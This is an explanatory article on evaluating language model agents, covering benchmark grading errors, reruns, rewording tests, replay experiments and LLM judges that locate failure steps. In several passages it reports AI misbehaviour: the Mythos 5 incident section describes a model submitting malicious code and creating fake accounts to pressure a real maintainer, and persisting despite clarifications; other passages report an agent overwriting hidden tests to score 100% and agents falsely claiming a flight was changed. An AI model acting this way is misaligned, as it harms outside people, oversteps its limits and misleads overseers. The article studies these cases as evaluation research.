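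A sequential test can reduce the number of runs needed by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the tester already knows that the old version fails 10% of the time and wants to know whether the new one fails 20% of the time. A pass is 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 times as likely under the higher failure rate, and a failure is twice as likely. The tester keeps a running product of these ratios, multiplying by 0.89 after each pass and by 2 after each failure. The tester stops and concludes that the new version is worse if the product reaches 18, or that it is not worse if the product falls to about 0.105.

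This takes about 54 runs on average, whichever failure rate is correct, compared with about 102 for a fixed-length test. Bhardwaj gives averages of 52 and 34 for the two rates, but the 34 doesn't follow from the method's formulas.

In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs on average, 78% fewer than a fixed 100. But the agents passed every run, and under the rule above, 20 passes in a row are enough to stop. The saving would be smaller for an agent that sometimes fails.

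The same experiments compared runs by a "fingerprint", a list of numbers describing features such as the tools used, the number of steps and the cost. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while pass rates never did, because every run passed. A changed fingerprint can be an early warning, but it may mean only that the agent found another way to do the task.

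## How can a tester show that a language model agent could have succeeded?

Repeating a run shows how often a language model agent fails at a task, but not whether it could have succeeded. Suppose a customer asks an agent to move a flight to Friday, and the grader marks the result as a failure. The agent may have made a mistake, but there are other possible explanations:

- **The task is impossible:** every Friday flight is full.
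- **The task is ambiguous:** two Friday flights have seats and the agent can't ask which one the customer wants, but the grader accepts only the morning flight.
- **The grader is wrong:** the agent booked the right flight, but the grader rejects the way it wrote the date.

### How often is the benchmark at fault?

Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic graders. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines 150 recorded runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agents were using websites or desktop software. Two language models independently labelled every run, and two groups of people then labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

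| Benchmark | Failures examined | Agent failed | Grader was wrong | Task was broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena (office forms) | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (questions about the live web) | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
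| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 22%. WebArena's grader rejected a correct list of five books. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. On AssistantBench, search engine errors and bot-detection tests blocked some agents.

Such errors can noticeably lower a score. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks and its 60 failures contain errors at the same rates. About 6.4 of those failures would really be successes, and about 2.8 would come from broken tasks that should not count. The corrected score would be 46.4 out of 97.2, or about 48%.

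This correction assumes that all 40 successes are real, which Dong and colleagues could not check because they examined only failures. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) assessed ten popular benchmarks and found both failures counted as successes and successes counted as failures. Seven of the benchmarks had faulty tasks, and seven had faulty grading.

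The τ-bench benchmark tests customer service agents. It deliberately includes impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, which the agent should refuse. These make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The grader counts such a task as passed if the booking records stay the same, so an agent that does nothing passes all of them. On the airline tasks, this do-nothing agent scored 38%, while an agent using GPT-4o scored 35%. A grader that also checked whether the agent had looked up the ticket's rules would distinguish an informed refusal from doing nothing.

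In OSWorld, by contrast, scores were too low because changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered one agent's score on the 46 tasks by 28 percentage points. That is the largest drop the broken tasks could cause, so the effect on most agents is probably smaller.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major problems in 25.7% of all tasks and in 20.6% of those that involve agents or tools. Leaving out flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark mentioned earlier, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work.

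Some of the flagged tasks are probably fine. Wang and colleagues could check the audit against 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed in their own tasks. An earlier model running the same audit had found 14 of these, but only 58% of its findings matched a problem on the list. Its true accuracy is higher, because the list was incomplete. The rise in scores is also ambiguous evidence, because scores would rise even if the auditor had only flagged difficult tasks.

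People can usually agree on whether the agent or the benchmark caused an error. In *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for building data pipelines, annotators made this judgment for a sample of 50 errors. Their agreement was 0.851 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the audit covered only tasks that one agent had failed, so it could have missed benchmark faults that affect other agents.

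### Successful runs as evidence

Dong and colleagues blamed the agent for 122 failures because they judged that nothing had prevented success. A successful run by a reference solution, another model or the tested model itself is stronger evidence that success was possible.

| Source of the successful run | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A reference solution that uses the agent's tools | The tools and records allow success, and the grader accepts it | Whether the instructions contain enough information |
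| Another model with the same instructions and tools | An agent can reach the accepted result from these instructions | Whether it guessed, or knew something the tested model doesn't |
| The tested model on a repeated run | The tested model is able to reach the accepted result | Whether it succeeded by luck |

Zhu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark include a program that solves its tasks automatically. The program must work under the same restrictions as the agent. For example, if it writes a new booking directly into an airline's database, its success shows only that the grader accepts the booking, not that the agent could have made it with its tools.

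A reference solution can also contain information that the agent never received. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) explains that reference programs usually come from existing code and are more complete than the instructions, which often omit assumptions built into the program. In the flight example, the author of the reference solution knows that the grader requires the morning flight. The solution passes every time, even though nobody could work out the right flight from the request.

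A success by another model is the same kind of evidence that the differential oracle provides for policies. It is useful only if the tester first restores the files and records to the same starting point. Dong and colleagues also warn that benchmark answers can end up in a model's training data or search results. A model that has seen the answer may succeed at a task that would be impossible from the instructions alone.

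The tester also has to check how the other model succeeded. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, without solving any of the problems, by overwriting the hidden tests with one that always passes. These passes would not show that the tasks were solvable.

A successful rerun of the same model is the best evidence that the tested agent itself could have succeeded, because the model has the same knowledge and abilities in both runs. But without exact replay, the two runs may differ in many steps, so the success doesn't show which step caused the original failure.

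### One success in many tries

As with reference policies, more tries make a lucky success more likely. The table gives the chances for ten independent runs of one agent.

| Chance of success per run | At least one success in 10 | 10 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |

A single success shows that success is possible, but does little to distinguish an agent that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time. To measure reliability, τ-bench introduced pass^*k*, the probability that all *k* runs succeed. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) cites τ-bench's finding that agents with a 60% success rate on single runs may succeed consistently on only 25% of tasks.

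An agent can also succeed by guessing. If the request doesn't say which of two Friday flights the customer wants, an agent that picks one at random will pass about half the time. Ten runs will almost certainly include a success, even though the agent had no way to know which flight was right. If several models each choose the morning flight about half the time, the request is probably ambiguous.

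A series of failures doesn't prove that a task is impossible. After 20 failures in a row, an agent's success rate could still be as high as about 14%, and the task might be easy for another agent.

### Two wordings of one task

A tester can also look for a successful run by rewording the request. Gupta adapts metamorphic relations to agents by comparing what the agents do rather than what they write. An action metamorphic relation links two wordings of a task that should leave the environment in the same final state, even if the agent takes different steps to get there.

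In one task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris on 5 January for Bob. One flight costs 500 and the other 300. A tester can reword the request by writing the date differently or adding an irrelevant detail, and the records should still show a confirmed booking for Bob on the cheaper flight. If the agent succeeds with one wording and fails with the other, the tools and records allowed success, so the failure was avoidable, provided that both requests contained the same relevant information.

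*ReliabilityBench* contains 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each in two agent designs. The tasks came in three versions:

- the original wording;
- a light rewording, with synonyms, different date formats or a different order of requirements;
- a heavier rewording, which could also include paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through.

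Each combination ran twice without tool faults and twice with them, for a total of 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs compared different types of tool fault.

Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the heavier rewording, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Each model had 160 runs per wording level, so Gemini's failures rose from 5 to 19. However, these runs cover only 20 tasks, with eight runs of each, so two tasks that always failed after rewording could explain the whole increase.

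The experiment also doesn't remove the need to know the right result. A separate program for each task checks whether the final state meets the goal, so the tester has to specify that goal in advance. Without such a program, the tester could compare the two final states directly. If only one final state is correct and the runs book different flights, at least one run is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which. But if the customer asks for any morning flight, the runs can book different flights and both be right.

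### False alarms from rewording

A metamorphic test gives a false alarm if the new wording changes the task. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* measured how often this happens in simpler tasks without tools, such as answering questions about a text. The researchers examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults and 38% to be false alarms.

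The most common cause of false alarms was a rewording that changed the input too much or too little. In one case, a change meant to imitate a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Other false alarms occurred because the software that compared answers sometimes failed to match two answers that both meant "unknown". Comparing an agent's final records avoids much of this second problem, because a booking either exists or doesn't, but it doesn't prevent false alarms when a rewording changes the meaning of the request.

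Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem. The researchers reran every failed comparison nine more times. Among the violations they examined by hand, 21% of the real faults failed all ten times, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by bad rewording. A rewording that changes the task will often keep producing a different answer, so a violation that appears in every run may be a reason to check the wording first. An older model wrote the more complex rewordings, and a current one might make fewer such mistakes.

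### Replaying a run with different information

Changing what the agent knows can help explain why it did something wrong. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's only booking after wrongly assuming there is a second one. The tester can restore the conversation to the point just before the cancellation, add the fact that there is only one booking, and let the agent continue. If it no longer cancels, the mistaken belief probably caused the error. If it still cancels, the cause is more likely a disposition, such as a tendency to finish the task even if that harms the customer.

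The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, used this approach after an incident in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's model Mythos 5 real internet access for a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, AISI (2026) found that the model had submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted.

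The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it might have attacked only because of that mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They started with an automatic summary of the run from just before the model submitted the code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications. Some stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and others removed details that the model had cited as signs of a simulation. The model then continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tool results, so nothing it did reached the real internet.

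The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, so it would probably stop in fewer than about 11% of such runs.

In separate runs, Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model directly about the maintainer. Given about four clarifications, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. That information was enough for the model to answer correctly when asked, but not enough to make it stop.

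This is strong evidence that missing information did not cause the attack, but it doesn't fully establish whether the cause was the model's beliefs or its disposition. The model may have reached a different conclusion while working on the task than when answering a question. When questioned after each turn, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although a language model rated the new tool results as evidence against this in 18 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that allow it to continue the task.

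The replay doesn't isolate the effect of any one fact because the researchers added clarifications in groups. The summary also still listed the malicious code among the next steps, so the replay tested whether the model would abandon a plan it had already begun, not whether it would start one.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs but stopped in the other 22, so it was able to stop from this point. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, never continued the attack, even without that instruction. It more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be being tested, so it might have acted differently if it had believed the situation was real.

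## Did the agent have the evidence it needed, and can a judge locate its error?

An agent that passes on a tool's false result may have ignored evidence against it, or may have had none. Replaying a run with extra information tests what the agent would have done if it had known more. A tester can also reconstruct what the agent knew at each step. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *SSCBench* for runs in which they had injected errors into the tools' results.

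### A flight change that never happened

In the main example, a customer asks an airline's agent to change a flight. The tester blocks the update but lets the tool report success. The stored reservation still shows the old flight, and the agent can see this by looking up the reservation again.

Suppose the agent falsely tells the customer that the flight has changed. In one run, it makes the claim before looking up the reservation. In another, it looks up the reservation first, sees the old flight and makes the claim anyway. An oracle that checks only the claim would treat the two runs alike, although only in the second did the agent ignore evidence it already had.

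To separate such runs, He and colleagues identify two steps in each. *T*ₑ is the step at which contradicting evidence has fully entered the conversation, and is infinite if that never happens. *T*ₛ is the step at which the agent first uses the affected fact in a message or tool call, correctly or not. The agent had the evidence in time if *T*ₑ < *T*ₛ. The agent "adopts" the error if it treats the false result as true at any point in the run. Using a doubtful value only to check it does not count as adoption.

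An observation counts as contradicting evidence only if it meets five conditions:

- Its source is at least as authoritative as the source of the false result.
- It concerns the same thing, such as the same reservation.
- It concerns the same state or request. If the agent has since made another change to the flight, a new lookup no longer shows whether the first change worked.
- The tester has not altered it to agree with the false result.
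- Together with what the agent already knows about the task and its tools, it is enough to contradict the false result.

The last condition excludes lookups that are merely related to the error. In another test, a tool reports the wrong option for an item in an order, such as the wrong colour. The product catalogue lists every valid variant, but checking it reveals the error only after the agent has established which variant the customer bought.

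### Could the evidence have arrived in time?

He and colleagues admit a test case only if the agent could have received the evidence before it needed it. Let *h* be the conversation up to the false result and *ρ* a possible continuation. At least one continuation must satisfy

*T*ₑ(*h*, *ρ*) < *T*ₛ(*h*, *ρ*) < ∞.

The continuation may use only the agent's ordinary tools and permissions, and only information the agent could have, such as a reservation number from the conversation. In the flight example, looking up the reservation before replying is enough.

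This rule resembles the definition of a safe state as one from which some policy avoids failure. One example is enough to prove the possibility. If He and colleagues find none, they leave the case unresolved rather than call it impossible.

A safe policy in the planning papers can rely on the full state, including facts hidden from the agent, but the continuation can't. A safe policy must also avoid failure whatever the environment does, while a single continuation shows only that the evidence can arrive. The continuation doesn't have to complete the task. It shows that the agent could have avoided a false claim, even if it couldn't have changed the flight. A case also doesn't have to give the agent any reason to look again.

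### What the agents saw

The experiment used the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, with 30 test cases for each of four kinds of error. Each of the five models faced an injected error only in tasks it had first solved without one, so it is unlikely that a task was too hard for the model. Three of the models ran each case up to three times, for a total of 1,191 runs with errors. The main analysis uses only each model's first run on each case.

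An agent may not notice evidence in the conversation that a tool result is false. For two kinds of error, the evidence arrived with the false result. In one, the tool gave a return date earlier than the outbound flight in the same record, and the agents adopted it in all 149 runs. In the other, the tool gave the wrong payment type, and the agents adopted it in 89 of 150 runs.

The suppressed updates gave more varied results. The agent adopted the error in 101 of 141 runs. In 17 of those 101, it had seen the evidence before it first used the false result. In 27 it saw the evidence only afterwards, and in 57 it never saw it. The table breaks down all 141 runs by model. Two of the totals could be off by one because the published percentages don't determine them exactly.

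| Model | Runs | Evidence in time | Evidence too late | No evidence | Adopted the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 | 18 or 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 | 26 or 27 |
| All | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 | 101 |

Agents adopted the error in all 84 runs without timely evidence, compared with 17 of the 57 runs with it. This is expected, since an agent that has seen only a success message will report success. The overall adoption rate of 72% therefore mostly reflects how rarely the agents checked.

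DeepSeek Flash accounted for most of the runs in which a model ignored evidence it had. It had the evidence in time in 25 runs and still adopted the error in 13 or 14 of them. GPT-5.6 Luna looked up the reservation in time in every run and adopted the error once. DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted the error every time but never saw the evidence, so its 100% adoption rate doesn't show how it would have used the evidence.

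In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent saw the evidence late, it no longer stood by the false claim at the end. In 14 of the 17 runs where the agent had the evidence from the start, it still stood by the claim at the end. Withdrawing a claim doesn't undo actions the agent took because of it, and He and colleagues did not measure whether the agents repaired the effects of those actions.

A program assigned these labels. Three people independently reviewed 120 of the runs with errors, and a fourth settled their disagreements. The program's label for adoption matched the human label in 111 of those runs, so some of the smaller counts could be off by one or two.

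### Is an agent that never checked to blame?

The agent can arguably be excused in the 57 runs without evidence. The tool's documentation states that a success message means the update is saved, and a human employee would normally rely on that. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at that point. By that definition, reporting the change straight after a success message would not be a mistake.

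But the agent lacked the evidence because it did not make an available lookup, which would have prevented the false claim. GPT-5.6 Luna made that lookup in every run, so the false claim was avoidable by the standard of the differential oracle.

Whether the agent should have looked depends on costs that the experiment does not include. Suppose a success message is false with probability *q*, a false claim costs *K*, and a lookup costs *c*. If the agent always acts on what it finds, checking pays when

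*qK* > *c*.

If one success message in 10,000 is false and a lookup costs 1 cent, checking saves money when a false claim costs more than $100. A missed flight could easily cost that much, but a wrong seat preference would not. For an agent like DeepSeek Flash, which ignored what it found about half the time, the threshold rises to about $200.

Every success message under study in the experiment was false, so *q* was 1 and checking was always worth it. The runs show that an agent doesn't check, but a developer needs the tools' real failure rate to decide whether this is a fault. A lookup wastes a little time and money whenever the update did go through, so unlike braking for a wall that the driver can't see, it is not always the best choice.

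The interface also affects whether agents check the evidence. He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted four of the models to read the reservation again. Across 115 pairs of runs, the number in which the agent had timely evidence fell from 54 to 0, and the number in which it adopted the error rose from 76 to 115. A developer could therefore prevent many of these false claims by changing the interface, without changing the model.

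A failure is more clearly the agent's error when the task required it to read something it skipped. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulates the back office of an online retailer, where the agent handles refunds, recalls and damage reports. In the hardest tasks, some facts appear only in images, such as a handwritten delivery date. In 17 of 33 failures on these tasks, the agent never opened an attachment. Canale and Soulis restored failed runs to an earlier step, replaced one action and let the same agent continue. When the new action made the agent read something it had skipped, its success rate was on average 41 percentage points higher than when it repeated its original action. Many of these agents could therefore use the evidence once they had it, and their error was failing to read it.

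### Can a language model judge find the error?

Deciding by hand what an agent knew at each step is slow, so testers would like a language model to read the run and name the step where the agent went wrong. He et al. tried this on the 120 runs that people had reviewed.

They used F1 to score the judge's verdicts on whether each run adopted the injected error. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged runs that adopted the error) and recall (the share of adopting runs that the judge flagged), and a perfect score is 1. The judge scored 0.64 when it had only the run, the tool descriptions and the airline's or shop's rules, and 0.82 when they also told it what the injected error was and what would contradict it.

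That score is less impressive than it looks because the agent had adopted the error in 88 of the 120 runs, so a judge that flagged every run without reading it would score 2 × 88 / (2 × 88 + 32) ≈ 0.85. The informed judge flagged most of the runs it assessed, including 16 of the 20 in which the agent had not adopted the error. It seems to have detected whether a run contained a false result rather than whether the agent relied on it. It also identified the exact step at which the agent first relied on the error in only 49% of the 88 runs in which the agent adopted it.

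Earlier work on locating errors gave similar results. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent language model systems. Their benchmark, Who&When, defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts needed 84 hours to mark these errors and the agents responsible, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. Because they worked from the logs, they had to imagine how each corrected run would have gone.

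Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the error in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. Reading the whole log worked best for identifying the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading one step at a time worked best for identifying the step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

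The judges also had an incomplete record. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) points out that the Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the input it received, so a judge can't always tell whether an agent misread its information or never got it.

### Checking the run before judging it

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge more information. It writes checks based on the tool descriptions, any written rules and the run so far. For example, if an agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available, AgentRx can write a check that counts the available options in the tool's response and compares the count with the agent's claim. It records each violation with the step where it occurred and the supporting evidence, and a language model judge uses this record to choose the critical step.

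The benchmark contains 170 failed runs. People marked the first failure from which the agent did not recover, which can come later than the error marked in Who&When. In one run that appears in both, the system recovered from the error marked in Who&When when it handed the job to another agent. It did not recover after an agent later invented a file path.

The table shows how often the judge, GPT-5, named the right step. The last column gives the best of several AgentRx settings for each group of tasks, so it slightly overstates the tool's accuracy.

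| Tasks | Failed runs | Median steps | Judge alone | Best AgentRx setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ-bench) | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from other benchmarks | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The length of the run made more difference than the tool. The largest gain, in customer service, was about five more correct answers in 39 runs. Violations can also mislead the judge. In one web task, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a file, but the judge blamed a blocked request that this mistake caused much later in the run.

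A more serious problem is that the judge did not recognize failures in which the agent lacked complete information at the point of failure. Barke and colleagues report accuracy by type of failure for two settings, and the judge never identified this type correctly in either. The annotators put a third of the customer service failures in this category.

AgentRx showed the same weakness when He and colleagues adapted it to their own runs. It detected 93% of the adopting runs in which the agent had the evidence in time and 90% of those in which the evidence came late, but only 9% of those in which it never came. Without the contradiction, a false claim looks the same in the log as a true one, so a judge that reads only the log is least likely to find the errors of an agent that never checks.

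### Are newer judges better?

Rahman and colleagues tested six newer models on runs in which people had marked the first mistake. The best model found the exact step in 26.8% of failed programming runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs, where an agent works by typing commands. On short scientific tasks, the best result was 63.2%. The models often came close, with GPT-5.5 landing within three steps of the marked mistake in 48.7% of the programming runs.

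The six models were also poor at telling whether a programming run had failed. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the failures. Flagging every run would give an F1 of about 0.68, since 306 of the 600 runs had failed. GPT-5.5 scored 0.70, and the other five models scored below 0.68. A small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on labelled runs located mistakes better than the large models did, which suggests that models can learn to locate them.

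Other 2026 results fall in the same range. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports 13.2% for the best existing method on 1,140 failed runs and 24.1% for its own method, both with DeepSeek V4 Flash. *ReCast* (2026) tested three recent models as step-by-step judges on Who&When and on the benchmark with fuller logs, and the models scored between about 11% and 32%.

A judge can score well at locating errors without understanding the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always names the last step was right in 67% to 96% of their cases. They also replayed 596 failed τ-bench runs to find the decisive step, after which the goal was out of reach. Only 66 runs (11%) had one. In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while it could still have succeeded. Those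 runs contain no faulty decision in the planning sense, so by convention the label marks the point where the agent gave up. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

### Restarting the agent from each step

All these accuracy figures treat a human label as the truth. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested the labels themselves by measuring where an agent's chance of success fell. They restored a failed programming run to the state after step *t* and let the agent continue many times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates

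V(*h*ₜ) = P(success | the agent continues from the first *t* steps).

Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of continuations from the start, 55% after step 5, 10% after step 6 and none after step 12. Most of the drop in success rate happened at step 6, even if the first error message appeared at step 12.

They did this for 47 failed runs, with an average of 331 continuations each, and asked four judges to mark the first mistake. The judges picked the step with the largest drop in the chance of success in only 7 of 188 answers. This alone is weak evidence against the judges, because in 30 of the runs the chance of success fell gradually over several steps. In simulations based on the measured curves, even the full procedure recovered the exact step only 28% of the time.

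Of 95 steps that judges marked as errors, 64 showed no drop in the agent's success rate. With as few as 16 continuations before and after each step, a real drop from 50% to 40% would be missed about a third of the time, so some of the 64 may have done a little harm. But most of the marked steps were not where the agent lost the task. The largest drop usually came earlier, often when the agent read a file and settled on a wrong explanation. Judges tended to mark the later step where the agent stated that explanation or acted on it.

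The newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each marked a "first mistake" in 8 of 10 successful runs, and in all 10 successful runs by a second, weaker agent. A person who marked some of the same runs did better on the successful ones, but half of that person's tested labels also showed no drop.

This method can't locate the error when the agent always fails, which is where testers most need help, because it measures the tested agent's chance of success rather than that of the best possible agent. In the car and wall example, the tested policy always crashes from (12, 4), so its chance of success is zero from the start and doesn't fall at the faulty decision. Shen and colleagues therefore used only the 21 of 150 tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, and could not study the 28 that it failed every time.

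Canale and Soulis cover such consistent failures by testing a proposed repair. A judge names a step and one replacement action, and the agent continues from there five times. If the agent succeeds four times with the replacement but only once when it repeats its original action, the judge scores 60 points. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points, although none of the differences between models was statistically significant. Always choosing the last step lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 45.2 to 28.1.

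A successful repair shows that the failure was avoidable, but the repaired step may not be where the agent first went wrong. One run failed because an email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine judges supplied a better email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations. Two other judges made the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five. A label that names a single step as the error would count only one of these two answers as correct.
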